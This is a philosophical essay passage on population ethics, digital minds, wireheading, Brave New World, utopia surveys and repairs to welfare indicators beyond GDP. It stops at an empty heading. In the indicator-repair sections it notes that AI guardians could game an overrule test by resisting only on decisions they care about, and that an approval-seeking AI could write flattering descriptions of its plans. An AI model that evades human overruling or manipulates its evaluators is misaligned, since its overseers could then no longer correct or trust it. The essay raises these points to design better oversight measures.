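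Shulman and Bostrom call these beings super-beneficiaries. They are a version of Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick used the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. If a loaf of bread gives a human 1 unit of well-being and the monster 100, a utilitarian must give the monster every loaf. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human one, but that a very large population raises the same problem and is easy to imagine.

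The monster's special capacity has little effect on survey averages, because however blissful it is, it can answer no higher than 10 and its answer counts once. Large numbers of digital minds can still skew these averages, while either large numbers or extraordinary capacity can skew a measure of total well-being. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents did not expect super-beneficiaries to matter much soon. Their median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would account for 7.5 per cent of digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind.

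People who reject utilitarianism face a milder form of the problem. Suppose a government taxes 1 per cent of output in the illustrative economy, or $100 trillion, and shares it out equally. If only the 8 billion humans qualify, each gets $12,500. If a trillion digital minds qualify too, everyone gets $99, which may be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a person. To prevent this, the government would have to treat humans more generously than digital minds with equal moral status, or limit how many copies anyone could make. Voting raises the same difficulty, because a digital majority could take control from humans democratically.

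Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. This would be nearly as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth, so humans could still be very rich. The compromise depends heavily on that expectation. In the illustrative economy, where output grows to 100 times its starting level, 0.01 per cent of output is $1 trillion, or $125 per human per year. Output would have to reach 6,000 times its starting level to give each human the original $7,500.

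### Three ways to value a larger population

A survey average also takes a side, usually unintentionally, in a philosophical dispute over how to compare populations of different sizes. Three common views are:

- total view: value = the sum of everyone's well-being
- average view: value = that sum divided by the number of people
- critical-level view: value = the sum of (each person's well-being − c), where c is a fixed level that a new life must exceed to make the world better

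To apply them to the illustrative economy, suppose that each rating is accurate and holds for a whole life, that a rating of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad, and that c is 5. The totals and critical-level values below are in billions.

| Population | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion humans at 7 | 56 | 7 | 16 |
| Humans at 3 and a trillion digital minds at 9 | 9,024 | 8.95 | 3,984 |
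| A trillion digital minds at 9 and no humans | 9,000 | 9 | 4,000 |
| Humans at 3 and a trillion digital minds at 4 | 4,024 | 3.99 | −1,016 |

All three views imply that the world with unhappy humans and a trillion happy digital minds is better than the world of contented humans alone. They differ on whether it would be better still without the humans. A life at 3 adds value on the total view, but on the other two it makes the world worse because it is below the average or the critical level.

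This does not mean that those two views favour killing anyone. Philosophers usually apply them to the whole lives of everyone who ever exists, so a person who is killed still counts, with a shorter and probably worse life. The views would only favour not bringing more such people into existence. A yearly survey average is cruder because people who die drop out of it.

If the digital minds' lives are worth only 4, the total view still ranks a trillion of them above a small, contented humanity. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for an extreme version of this, in which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. The average and critical-level views avoid that result when the digital minds' lives are worth 4, but they provide no grounds for objecting when those lives are worth 9.

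Someone who thinks the world has become worse in that case needs a different principle, such as the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". The digital minds' happiness would then be no reason to create them, while the harm to existing humans would be a reason not to. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. But even under the strict version, the digital minds' interests count too once they exist.

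Another option is to give priority to the worst off, who are at 3 instead of 7. On all three views, it would be better to have the same digital minds with humans still at 7, so making humans worse off could be justified only if it allowed more digital minds to exist or gave them better lives.

### Is the human reaction a prejudice?

Some people would see a trillion flourishing digital minds as a wonderful outcome, and horror at it as prejudice in favour of humans. Shulman and Bostrom present the case for this view without fully endorsing it. They start from the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of cells or silicon and however they were created. They also ask how favouring humans over such beings differs from racial supremacy, since people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other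 humans.

One reply is that communities may put their own members first, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But such a preference would not exclude digital minds that live among us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people may have closer ties to an AI colleague or assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

A better test is to replace the digital minds with humans. Suppose a trillion human settlers arrived and rated their lives 9, while the 8 billion original inhabitants fell from 7 to 3. Most people would surely still object, so their objection cannot be only prejudice against digital minds. They would object because the original inhabitants lost much of what made their lives good and perhaps, like the wards of AI, their say over the future. If humans in the future with digital minds stayed at 7 or above and kept their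 say, much of the objection would disappear, and any remaining unease could well be prejudice.

Doubting that digital minds feel anything need not be prejudice either. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that they are conscious must also think it equally likely that the trillion happy lives do not exist. But that person also has a reason not to treat digital minds as equipment, because doing so would carry an even chance of wronging a trillion beings.

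Finally, people may feel uneasy because somebody designed the digital minds to be content. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to protect humans' rights and property, and then ask whether it is wrong to engineer consent in this way. This sounds like the World State, where technicians make Epsilons who are happy to run lifts. Shulman and Bostrom note two differences between designing a digital mind and conditioning a human. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. Engineers might also be able to build a digital mind without the conflicting desires that conditioning may suppress in a human.

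These differences weaken the comparison with Huxley's novel. The Epsilon could have been an Alpha, but a digital mind designed from the start to enjoy serving humans may never have had another life to lose. It is therefore harder to say how its maker has wronged it, even for someone sure that making it was wrong.

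## Whether the sense of wrongness can be trusted

Someone who is sure that a future is wrong, yet cannot say whom it wrongs, may be mistaken. The high scores could be accurate, and people could be recoiling for reasons that have little to do with how good life there would be. This suspicion has some support, because people are also unenthusiastic about imagined worlds with nothing obviously wrong in them.

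### Why described utopias put people off

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopias from existing books, wrote a few more, and asked several hundred people to rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4, according to his *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. The highest-rated description stressed freedom, with people allowed to do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life and to choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because most raters identified with the political left. A description centred on government scored very badly.

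In the winning description, everyone is also wealthy, happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, so this world would probably do well on all six indicators. It still averaged less than 4. A lukewarm reaction to a high-scoring future is therefore weak evidence of a hidden fault, though the horror many people feel at mass wireheading is a much stronger reaction.

The raters liked single improvements much better than whole utopias. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* lists no hunger, no violent conflict, and no discrimination by race or gender as three that scored 4.5 or more. Karnofsky thinks whole utopias do worse because detailed descriptions make them sound dull, uniform and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people enjoy overcoming difficulties and often become friends by struggling through them together. They sound uniform because a writer can describe only a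 few ways of life, and readers imagine everyone having to live like that. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name and would miss in a very different world.

The survey did not test this explanation, but it fits Karnofsky's own response to a summary of *Walden Two* (1948), B. F. Skinner's novel about a community with a four-hour working day and plenty of time for music, chess and tennis. Each sentence of the summary sounded like an improvement on ordinary life, but Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain, which the summary did not mention.

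Karnofsky also suggests that a description of today's world could sound like a horrible dystopia to most people from a thousand or even fifty years ago, although life has probably improved a great deal. Sexual norms, for example, have moved somewhat towards those of *Brave New World*, but the change came gradually, and people who want to be monogamous still can be. Horror at an unfamiliar world is clearly fallible, but it isn't always wrong. Some of what would horrify a medieval visitor, such as nuclear weapons, ought to worry us too.

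A reaction can also fade without having been a mistake. The citizens of the World State in *Brave New World* have lost it completely. The writer George Dvorsky argued that the book "is not the terrifying dystopia it used to be". The New Atlantis mocked the idea that we have become too enlightened to worry about such things, now that genetic techniques that might once have repelled people are common. People can lose a reaction by learning that it was groundless, or merely by getting used to something bad.

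### How much happiness people want

People disagree about what an ideal society would be like. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2023) found that most participants in Australia, China, Britain and the United States favoured one of four visions of society: modern green, primitivist, futurist or religious. The popularity of each differed between countries.

This kind of disagreement could explain some of Karnofsky's low averages. If the four ideals had equal support, and people rated their own ideal 5 and the others 3, each would average 3.5 even though a quarter of the raters loved it. A primitivist utopia would presumably have a low GDP per person, so the people who want it would not be impressed by a future with a high GDP per person.

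Most people don't ask for the maximum even of things they agree are good. *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then analysed answers from another 5,650 in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and for freedom it meant absolute freedom. The averages across the five mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the larger study, they ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. In the first study, fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness, while more than a third chose it for health.

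Culture made a modest difference. In the larger study, people in places shaped by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism averaged about 72, and people elsewhere about 78. Hornsey and colleagues link the gap to the belief that good and bad experiences depend on each other. Someone who believes this may refuse a life without sadness because it seems impossible rather than too pleasant.

If people mean what they say, a population with an affect balance of plus 100 has exceeded most people's ideal. But most participants didn't choose complete health either, and they can hardly have wanted to be slightly ill, so some may just avoid the ends of a scale. Their answers also seem to depend on current conditions. Asked how long they would like to live, they gave a median of 90 years, only a little above current life expectancy. With a pill for eternal youth, the median in the first study rose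 to 120, and only 29 per cent wanted to live forever. People who had grown up expecting to live for 300 years would probably not have chosen 90.

### Pearce's defence of engineered happiness

David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, blames Huxley for much of the public's distrust of the idea. In *Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering* (on his website since 2000; also in his *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, 2017), he argues that Huxley's novel has become a false symbol for any society where everyone is happy. He says that Huxley gave the World State features "calculated to alienate his audience", such as castes, electric shocks for small children and the loss of family life, and that readers then blame happiness for the disgust these features cause.

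Pearce adds that the World State isn't even very happy. Soma produces a shallow contentment, and citizens need it because they still have gloomy thoughts. Many of the bad features are also unnecessary. Robots could do the menial work, so nobody would have to damage embryos to produce Epsilons, and the same biotechnology could give everyone a good mind and a long life. Pearce also finds the ban on history puzzling, since learning how horrible the past was would make the present look good.

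Pearce would instead raise people's baseline mood, mainly by genetic engineering. A few people are already exceptionally cheerful nearly all the time without being manic, and Pearce describes them as energetic, creative and responsive to their surroundings. In a population with even higher baselines, a setback would still feel worse than a success, but both would feel good. Supporters of rival football teams could all be happier and keep their loyalties, even though their teams can't all win.

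Pearce imagines that we discover a civilisation without ageing, disease or unpleasant experience. Its members would think we were crazy if we urged them to bring these back, which shows how strange our attachment to suffering might look from outside. Pearce also reports an informal poll that asked what temperament people would choose for a future child, on a scale from −10 (chronic severe depression) to +10 (lifelong bliss). The average was around 7 or 8. Without details of who answered, the poll is only weak evidence that engineered happiness becomes more attractive when people choose it for someone they expect to love.

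In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick replies that we should look at how people actually use such technologies, and that genetic engineering goes to those who can afford it. This is a good reason to doubt that Pearce's future would arrive in the form he describes, but no reason to think that life in it would be bad.

### The reversal test

In Pearce's imagined civilisation, happiness is the status quo and suffering is the proposed change. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned a related idea into a general method for detecting status quo bias. This bias can be strong even in everyday matters. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred to keep it and 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service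 that the others had. Among those with unreliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it and only 6 per cent wanted the reliable kind.

The test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Let v(p) be how good the consequences are when the quantity is at level p, let p₀ be its present level, and let d be a small change. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease must believe that:

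v(p₀ + d) < v(p₀) and v(p₀ − d) < v(p₀)

If a person thinks that either raising or lowering something would make things worse, she must think its present level is better than the levels on either side. Few levels can be, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask her for a reason, and suspect status quo bias if she has none.

Their main example is intelligence, but they say the test also applies to emotional well-being. Suppose that average affect balance is plus 30 and a safe treatment would raise it to plus 40:

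1. A critic says that the treatment would make the world worse.
2. We ask whether lowering affect balance to plus 20 would make the world better. The critic says no.
3. The critic must now explain why plus 30 is better than both.
4. She might say that evolution set our moods at a useful level. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution favours traits that spread our genes, which may not be the ones that make our lives go well.
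5. She might say instead that happier people would ignore dangers. That is a real reason if it is true, and evidence could settle it.
6. If no reason holds up, her objection was probably status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord also have a double version of their reversal test for people who worry about the costs and risks of changing anything. In it, a pollutant lowers everyone's mood by ten points, and people take a treatment that permanently raises it by ten. Years later the pollutant disappears, and affect balance starts rising to plus 40. Hardly anyone would poison the water to stop this. But if plus 40 is worth keeping then, it was probably worth reaching before the pollutant appeared.

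These arguments support Pearce's higher baseline much better than they support wireheading. Bostrom and Ord note that the test gives a less definite answer about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. A defender of wireheading could respond by repeating the small step, from 40 to 50 and so on up to 100. But the argument then depends on every step leaving the rest of life unchanged, and the last ones don't. At plus 100 nobody has any unpleasant feelings, so nobody grieves when a friend dies, which gives a critic a reason for stopping short of the maximum. Pearce would answer that grief could become a milder kind of bliss, but many people would doubt that this was still grief.

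To apply the test to control in the ward scenario, we can measure control as the share of major decisions that people could reverse if they wanted to. The guardians would reduce this share to zero, and a critic who objects must say whether increasing it would also be bad. Many critics pass the test because they would welcome an increase, since they think voters already have too little say over governments and large companies. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, an American philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass too, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

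Other critics think the present balance is about right, and they need to explain why. They might say that judges protect minorities better when a majority can't overturn their rulings at will. That is a reason to put some decisions out of voters' reach, but not all of them. Having no control also differs from having any other amount, because people who have lost all control can't vote to get some back. Bostrom and Ord accept an appeal to risk as a good reply when the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

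Bostrom and Ord's test is harder on people who object to each small step. Handing one more task to a reliable system will often look like an improvement, and anyone who opposes it but would not take back the last task handed over has to explain why the handovers should stop there. A society could drift into wardship through many such steps. But the test deals only with consequences, so it can't be used to rebut Pettit's objection to unchecked power.

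### Debunked and unexplained reactions

An explanation debunks a reaction if it would produce the same reaction whether or not the future was bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of bad futures would repel readers, but so would 80 per cent of good ones, simply because they are unfamiliar. Someone who began by thinking that a future was as likely to be good as bad, and then felt repelled by it, should raise the chance that it is bad only to:

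0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Now suppose that without the unfamiliar details, 60 per cent of bad futures would still repel readers but only 15 per cent of good ones would. Repulsion would then raise the chance to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.80

Debunking a reaction doesn't show that a future is good. It puts the reader roughly back where she started.

A reaction is merely unexplained if nobody has found either a principle that justifies it or a reason to discount it. Such a reaction still deserves some weight. Native speakers often know that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and linguists rightly treat their judgement as evidence. Reactions to strange futures deserve less trust than judgements about grammar, because speakers have heard a vast number of sentences and nobody has lived in a society of wireheads. Outsiders can misjudge even lives that exist now, as the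 surveys of disabled people showed.

### The scenarios without their extras

An obvious reply to Pearce's complaint about Huxley is that readers are right to recoil from castes and electric shocks, which a high happiness score was never meant to excuse. To test whether their reaction also counts against the happiness, we can imagine the same society without those wrongs and see how much of the reaction remains.

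In a version of *Brave New World* without the cruelty, everyone would have an Alpha's abilities, robots would run the lifts, nobody would give babies electric shocks, and people would live to a healthy old age. The state would still play lessons to sleeping children and ban old books. Much of the horror would be gone, but the central objection would hold because citizens still couldn't examine and reject what the state taught them. Life satisfaction would be close to 10 out of 10 in both versions, so the revised one is still a counterexample to treating high ratings as proof of a good life.

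If the sleep lessons and censorship also end, and anyone can refuse soma, the citizens become educated, long-lived people who have a safe drug for bad moods and enjoy parties and elaborate sports. Some readers will still find them shallow, but that reaction is much weaker. Karnofsky's explanation covers most of it, since the novel shows one way of life and the reader imagines everybody living it. Huxley came to see drugs differently. His last novel, *Island* (1962), which Pearce traces to his experiences with mescaline and LSD, describes a society he meant as a real utopia. Drug use was apparently not what made the World State a dystopia, even for Huxley.

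Mass wireheading also has incidental features that are easy to remove. The electric current could go only to adults who ask for it, produce real pleasure and not just craving, come from a harmless cap instead of surgery, and switch off every month so that each person can decide again. A single volunteer who keeps choosing the cap under these conditions no longer seems like a victim, though her choice may seem odd.

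The sense of wrongness returns when everyone chooses wireheading. Karnofsky, who calls a world of constant pleasure "off-the-charts dull, homogeneous, and alien", points out that many changes sound bad when we imagine everyone making them. The charge of dullness is partly a mistake, because the reader would be bored watching the wireheads, who are never bored themselves. But nobody in this world loves anyone, learns anything or brings up a child. No redesign can remove that loss, because putting those things back would give us Pearce's higher baseline instead of wireheading.

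Even Pearce advises against universal wireheading for now, because wireheads would not want to raise children and would stop responding to their surroundings. He leaves open whether machines might one day do all the unpleasant work while people enjoy uniform bliss. His objections are practical, so they don't explain why that future still seems empty to many people. An objective list theory that includes love and knowledge would explain it. A hedonist has to say that the emptiness is an illusion. Squeamishness about electrodes can't be the whole cause of that impression, since in the experience machine surveys most people gave reality some weight even when the pleasure was equal.

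Readers add few assumptions of their own to the ward scenario, but some suspect that the guardians will turn cruel or that life will have no purpose. The unease shrinks if neither is true, and it might disappear for many readers if the wards could also leave, as citizens of Banks's Culture can. Karnofsky describes a world with four doors, each leading to a different utopia, where people can arrange to come back and choose again. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although none of the four utopias satisfies him by itself.

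A fairer comparison would be between two worlds with equally kind guardians and equally happy people. The only difference is that people in one world can dismiss the guardians by a vote, though they never hold one. Many readers would probably prefer the world with the vote. Karnofsky's survey can't confirm this, because his freedom utopia also promised wealth, happiness and friends. Readers may also want the vote as insurance, but someone who would want it even with guardians she accepts as perfect values control for its own sake.

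Status quo bias doesn't explain that preference well, since many of the people who have it want more control than they have today. A better explanation may be that people learned to hate having masters because real masters were rarely kind. If so, people would dislike even perfect guardians, and their dislike would not be evidence against them. It would still be sensible toward any guardian whose perfection nobody could check.

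## Repairs to the indicators and the scenarios that survive them

Where the sense of wrongness holds up, the indicators need repair. Governments have begun with GDP. An economy can grow while vital parts of people's well-being get worse, as the UN explained in *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). The UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in 2025, at the request of member states. In May 2026, the group's *Counting What Counts* proposed indicators that countries could use alongside GDP. There are 31, including some for equity and inclusion, according to the World Happiness Foundation's *The Compass and the Shadow Map*.

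The group designed its dashboard for today's countries. Futures less like the present need stronger repairs to the indicators, and the table shows which of five repairs would signal a problem in each scenario.

| Scenario | Measuring freedom and influence | Judges alive today | Separate groups with floors | Multiplying the six indicators | Right to leave or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave New World | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
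| Wireheading from infancy | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Wireheading that adults choose and renew monthly | no | probably | no | no | no |
| Shared experience machine, measured from inside | no | partly | no | no | only if an outsider checks |
| Wards of AI | yes, if it covers the power to overrule | probably | no | no | yes |
| Unhappy humans among happy digital minds | only if humans lost their say | probably | yes | not reliably | only if humans cannot undo it |
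| Miserable digital workers recorded as equipment | no | only if the judges know about them | only if they count as a group | no | only if it covers the workers |

### Measuring freedom and human influence

Adding a freedom index would help a lot if a government tracked only income and happiness, because the World State scores close to 0 on it. But a society whose people are wards of AI can score 88 or more out of 100. Kulveit and colleagues' measures of human influence come closer to detecting the problem, though AI guardians that do what the public wants could still score well on any measure that compares policy with public opinion.

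A better measure would test whether people can overrule the guardians. Each year, citizens chosen by lot could pick 20 major decisions at random and try to reverse them. The indicator would be the share of attempts that succeed. Guardians could still cheat by resisting only on the decisions they cared about. If those were one in 100, a sample of 20 would include none of them 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20).

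Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make increasing human power an AI system's objective. Their formula accounts for a wide variety of possible human goals and adds up people's long-term power with an aversion to inequality and risk, so a gain for the powerful does not easily make up for a loss to the weak. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they cautiously suggest that increasing such a measure without pushing it to the extreme might be safer than having AI maximise utility directly.

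Counting the goals a person could achieve, including ones she doesn't have, should help detect adaptive preferences. A Delta in *Brave New World* with five wants, all met, would score 1 on preference satisfaction. If she could achieve only ten of 100 goals that she might have had, including reading and living alone, her power would be 0.1. The wards' lack of power is harder to detect this way because they can achieve almost any personal goal and would fail only on the few goals that concern how society is run. Their score therefore depends on how much weight the designers give to those few.

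Measures of influence have drawbacks. They lower a future's score when people delegate decisions they are glad to be rid of, and they count human control as good even when it is control over other beings, such as digital minds.

People who freely choose wireheading would still pass. If their stimulation caps switch off every month and elections take place during the break, they keep all their rights and can change any policy they dislike.

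### Asking people alive today

Sumner's authenticity condition discards ratings that are uninformed or that come from manipulation. A more drastic repair is to ignore the inhabitants' ratings and have well-informed people today judge the future instead. A government could give a random sample of citizens an accurate description of that future and ask whether they would want their grandchildren to live in it. Sleep lessons couldn't corrupt their answers, since only the future's inhabitants receive them.

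The drawback is that outsiders overrule the people who live in that future, and outsiders have the biases that the reversal test exposes. Someone also has to write the description of the future, and an AI system seeking approval for its plans would be very good at writing a favorable one.

The judges may also share a moral error that they can't see. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid moral catastrophes such as slavery and the subjugation of women. Often these wrongs were not obvious, even to the victims. A panel of respectable citizens in a slave-owning society might well have approved a rich, contented future that included slavery.

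Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and they say this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. A panel that saw nothing wrong with factory farming could approve a future that extended it to other planets. A larger panel would not help much if its members tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a thousand members would be about as reliable as two independent ones.

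The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* applies the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that we can't know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who ranks possible futures has to guess what their inhabitants will learn and come to value. This is a good reason not to treat today's judgments as final, but a weaker reason to ignore them, since people already know enough to object to giving babies electric shocks.

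### Separate groups, each with a floor

In the economy dominated by digital minds, overall average life satisfaction rose to 8.95, while the average among humans fell from 7 to 3. If a rule required each group to average at least 5, this future would fail however happy the digital minds were.

A floor can impose large losses on some groups for small gains to others. Compare a world where 8 billion humans are at 4.9 and a trillion digital minds are at 9 with a world where everyone is at 5. The rule rules out the first world and allows the second, although the humans are a tenth of a point better off in the second and each digital mind is four points worse off. A softer rule could give extra weight to groups near the floor, but then a large enough gain elsewhere could again outweigh human misery.

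The rule can also reward getting rid of people. If the unhappy humans died out, no human group would be below 5, so the statisticians would have to treat a vanished group as a failure instead of leaving its row blank. They would also have to decide which groups the rule covers, because it would not protect miserable digital workers if the national accounts listed them as software.

Floors only catch unhappiness that people report. They don't rule out the World State, where people in every caste would rate their lives close to 10, or futures of wireheads or wards, who would give similar ratings.

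### Multiplying instead of averaging

The way an indicator combines its dimensions decides how much a single disaster can lower the score. Suppose a future has ten dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, and nine are perfect while the tenth is at 0.05:

- arithmetic mean = (9 × 1 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.905
- geometric mean = (1^9 × 0.05)^(1/10) = 0.74
- product = 1^9 × 0.05 = 0.05

Compare this with a future in which all ten dimensions are at 0.8.

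| Future | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine dimensions at 1, one at 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| All ten dimensions at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The arithmetic mean is higher for the future with the disaster, while the geometric mean and the product are higher for the balanced one. The latter two measures always rank futures in the same order if the number of dimensions stays the same, because the geometric mean is a root of the product.

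The product and the geometric mean can disagree about gambles. A planner might have to choose between the future with one disaster and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of perfection and a 90 per cent chance of zero on every indicator. The lottery has an expected score of 0.1 by either method, which is twice that future's product but far below its geometric mean of 0.74. A planner who maximised the expected product would therefore take the lottery.

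The geometric mean and the product also differ when someone adds dimensions. With 29 perfect dimensions and one at 0.05, the geometric mean rises to 0.905, so a government could hide a disaster by measuring more things that were going well. The product stays at 0.05, but it falls sharply when many dimensions have small shortfalls. If each of 31 indicators were at 0.97, an extraordinary achievement, their product would be only 0.39.

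Multiplying penalizes people who willingly do without something. A community that wanted a simple life on the land could score close to zero because its income was tiny, even though its members might regard that as a success.

Multiplying the indicators also helps only when at least one of them is already low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wards might score 1 on GDP, HDI and preference satisfaction, 0.9 on both life satisfaction and affect balance, and 0.88 on freedom. The product is 0.71, which is high for a product of six such numbers. Inside a shared experience machine, every indicator can be at its maximum, in which case the product is 1.

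### Being able to leave or go back

Another repair requires that individuals can leave an arrangement and that society can undo it. Unlike the others, it can be applied without knowing what a good life is. MacAskill's *Better Futures* has a similar aim in recommending "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks viatopia would probably have a very low risk of extinction, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

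The World State fails this test, and so does any guardian that people cannot dismiss. The test is harder to apply to the experience machine, because a person who believes her simulated life is real will not ask to leave. The right to leave is useless to her unless someone wakes her and tells her that her life was simulated.

Keeping a future reversible can have drawbacks. To take over from AI guardians, humanity would need enough people who could run power stations, hospitals and courts without them, and would have to train those people for work that machines did better. Some decisions are also valuable because they are hard to reverse. The people who abolished slavery, for example, did not want a later majority to be able to bring it back.

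Voluntary wireheading gets through this repair as well. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people outside start wearing the cap each month and 0.1 per cent of those wearing it stop. The share s settles where the two flows are equal:

- 0.02 × (1 − s) = 0.001 × s
- s = 0.02 / 0.021, or about 0.95

In the long run, 95 per cent of the population are wireheads, and all of them could have stopped last month. Someone who still thinks this future is bad for the wireheads needs an objective list theory, while a hedonist can say that the repair worked and that people chose this future freely.

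### A happy society with an unnoticed flaw

A future could also pass all five tests and still lose most of its potential value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue with an example they call common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

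Many people would say this is about as good as a future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view behind this reaction "easygoing liberalism". Its supporters care mainly that people get to live the lives they want, so they think abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a mostly great future.

To explain how such a world could fall short, the essay first defines amounts of value through gambles. Extinction has a value of 0. The best feasible future has a value of 1, and means one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. The value of any other future F is then:

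v(F) = p, where F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9. If common-sense utopia had a value of 0.4, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to believe at first. They add that one can think a gamble has more value and still think it wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

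Their clearest example of a flaw that could lose most of this value is the mistreatment of digital beings. If people own these beings as they own software today, the beings may be far worse off than they could have been, even if they do not suffer. Owning them may be wrong in itself, however much they enjoy their work, or switching them off may amount to killing on an enormous scale. But giving them full rights could let them outvote humans, and if distinctively human values matter, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. Human citizens could be content under any of these policies, so surveys of them would not reveal the mistake.

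A civilisation can also go badly wrong by relying on a mistaken theory of well-being. If an objective list theory is true, filling the galaxy with blissful machines wastes nearly everything, while if hedonism is true, a civilisation full of friendship, art and achievement wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss. The essay lists many more questions of this kind, including how to divide up space and how much suffering to allow for the sake of autonomy. For most of them, no policy looks safe on every reasonable moral view.

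Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest that the value of a future may resemble a product of factors more than a sum. In their simplest model, each of N factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the future is 0.5^N. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them has a value of 0.48.

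Only some of these losses are failures of welfare indicators. If a civilisation stays small when it could have filled a galaxy with happy people, its welfare figures are still accurate for everyone who exists.

### Which moral views are hard to satisfy?

The product model assumes that one bad factor ruins the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without that assumption, by asking what kind of moral view would make a mostly great future easy to reach.

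On a total utilitarian view, twice as many resources put to the best use produce twice as much value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that occupied only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Achieving all that was possible would also require using the resources for whatever produces the most value per unit, which is probably something very specific.

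The obvious alternative is to put a ceiling on value, low enough that one happy star system can get halfway there. Such a view still has to combine good and bad things somehow. If it scores them separately and symmetrically, with limits of 1 and −1, the calculation goes like this:

1. One star system of common-sense utopia scores 0.5.
2. One star system of equally intense misery scores −0.5.
3. A civilisation fills 10^22 star systems, and all but one of them flourish.
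4. Its good parts score almost 1 and its one bad system scores −0.5, so its total is just under 0.5.

One bad star system in ten thousand billion billion has cost half the value, so this view is extremely hard to satisfy too.

A view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. The single bad system then hardly matters, and mostly great futures become easy to reach. But if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, the future would be worth nothing, and adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. They also note that such views may favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

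In the forum discussion *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter called OscarD proposed a different version that multiplies average welfare by a function of population that rises more and more slowly. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others would barely change the total. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed a view of this kind. He agreed that it avoids the sudden jump from worthless to mostly great, but thought it would probably still make near-term extinction look good.

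These arguments have less force against someone who refuses to assign a number to every future. Assigning those numbers requires being able to compare any two futures, including a small world of deep friendships and a vast one of simple pleasures. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views do not allow this.

### Objections to "No Easy Eutopia"

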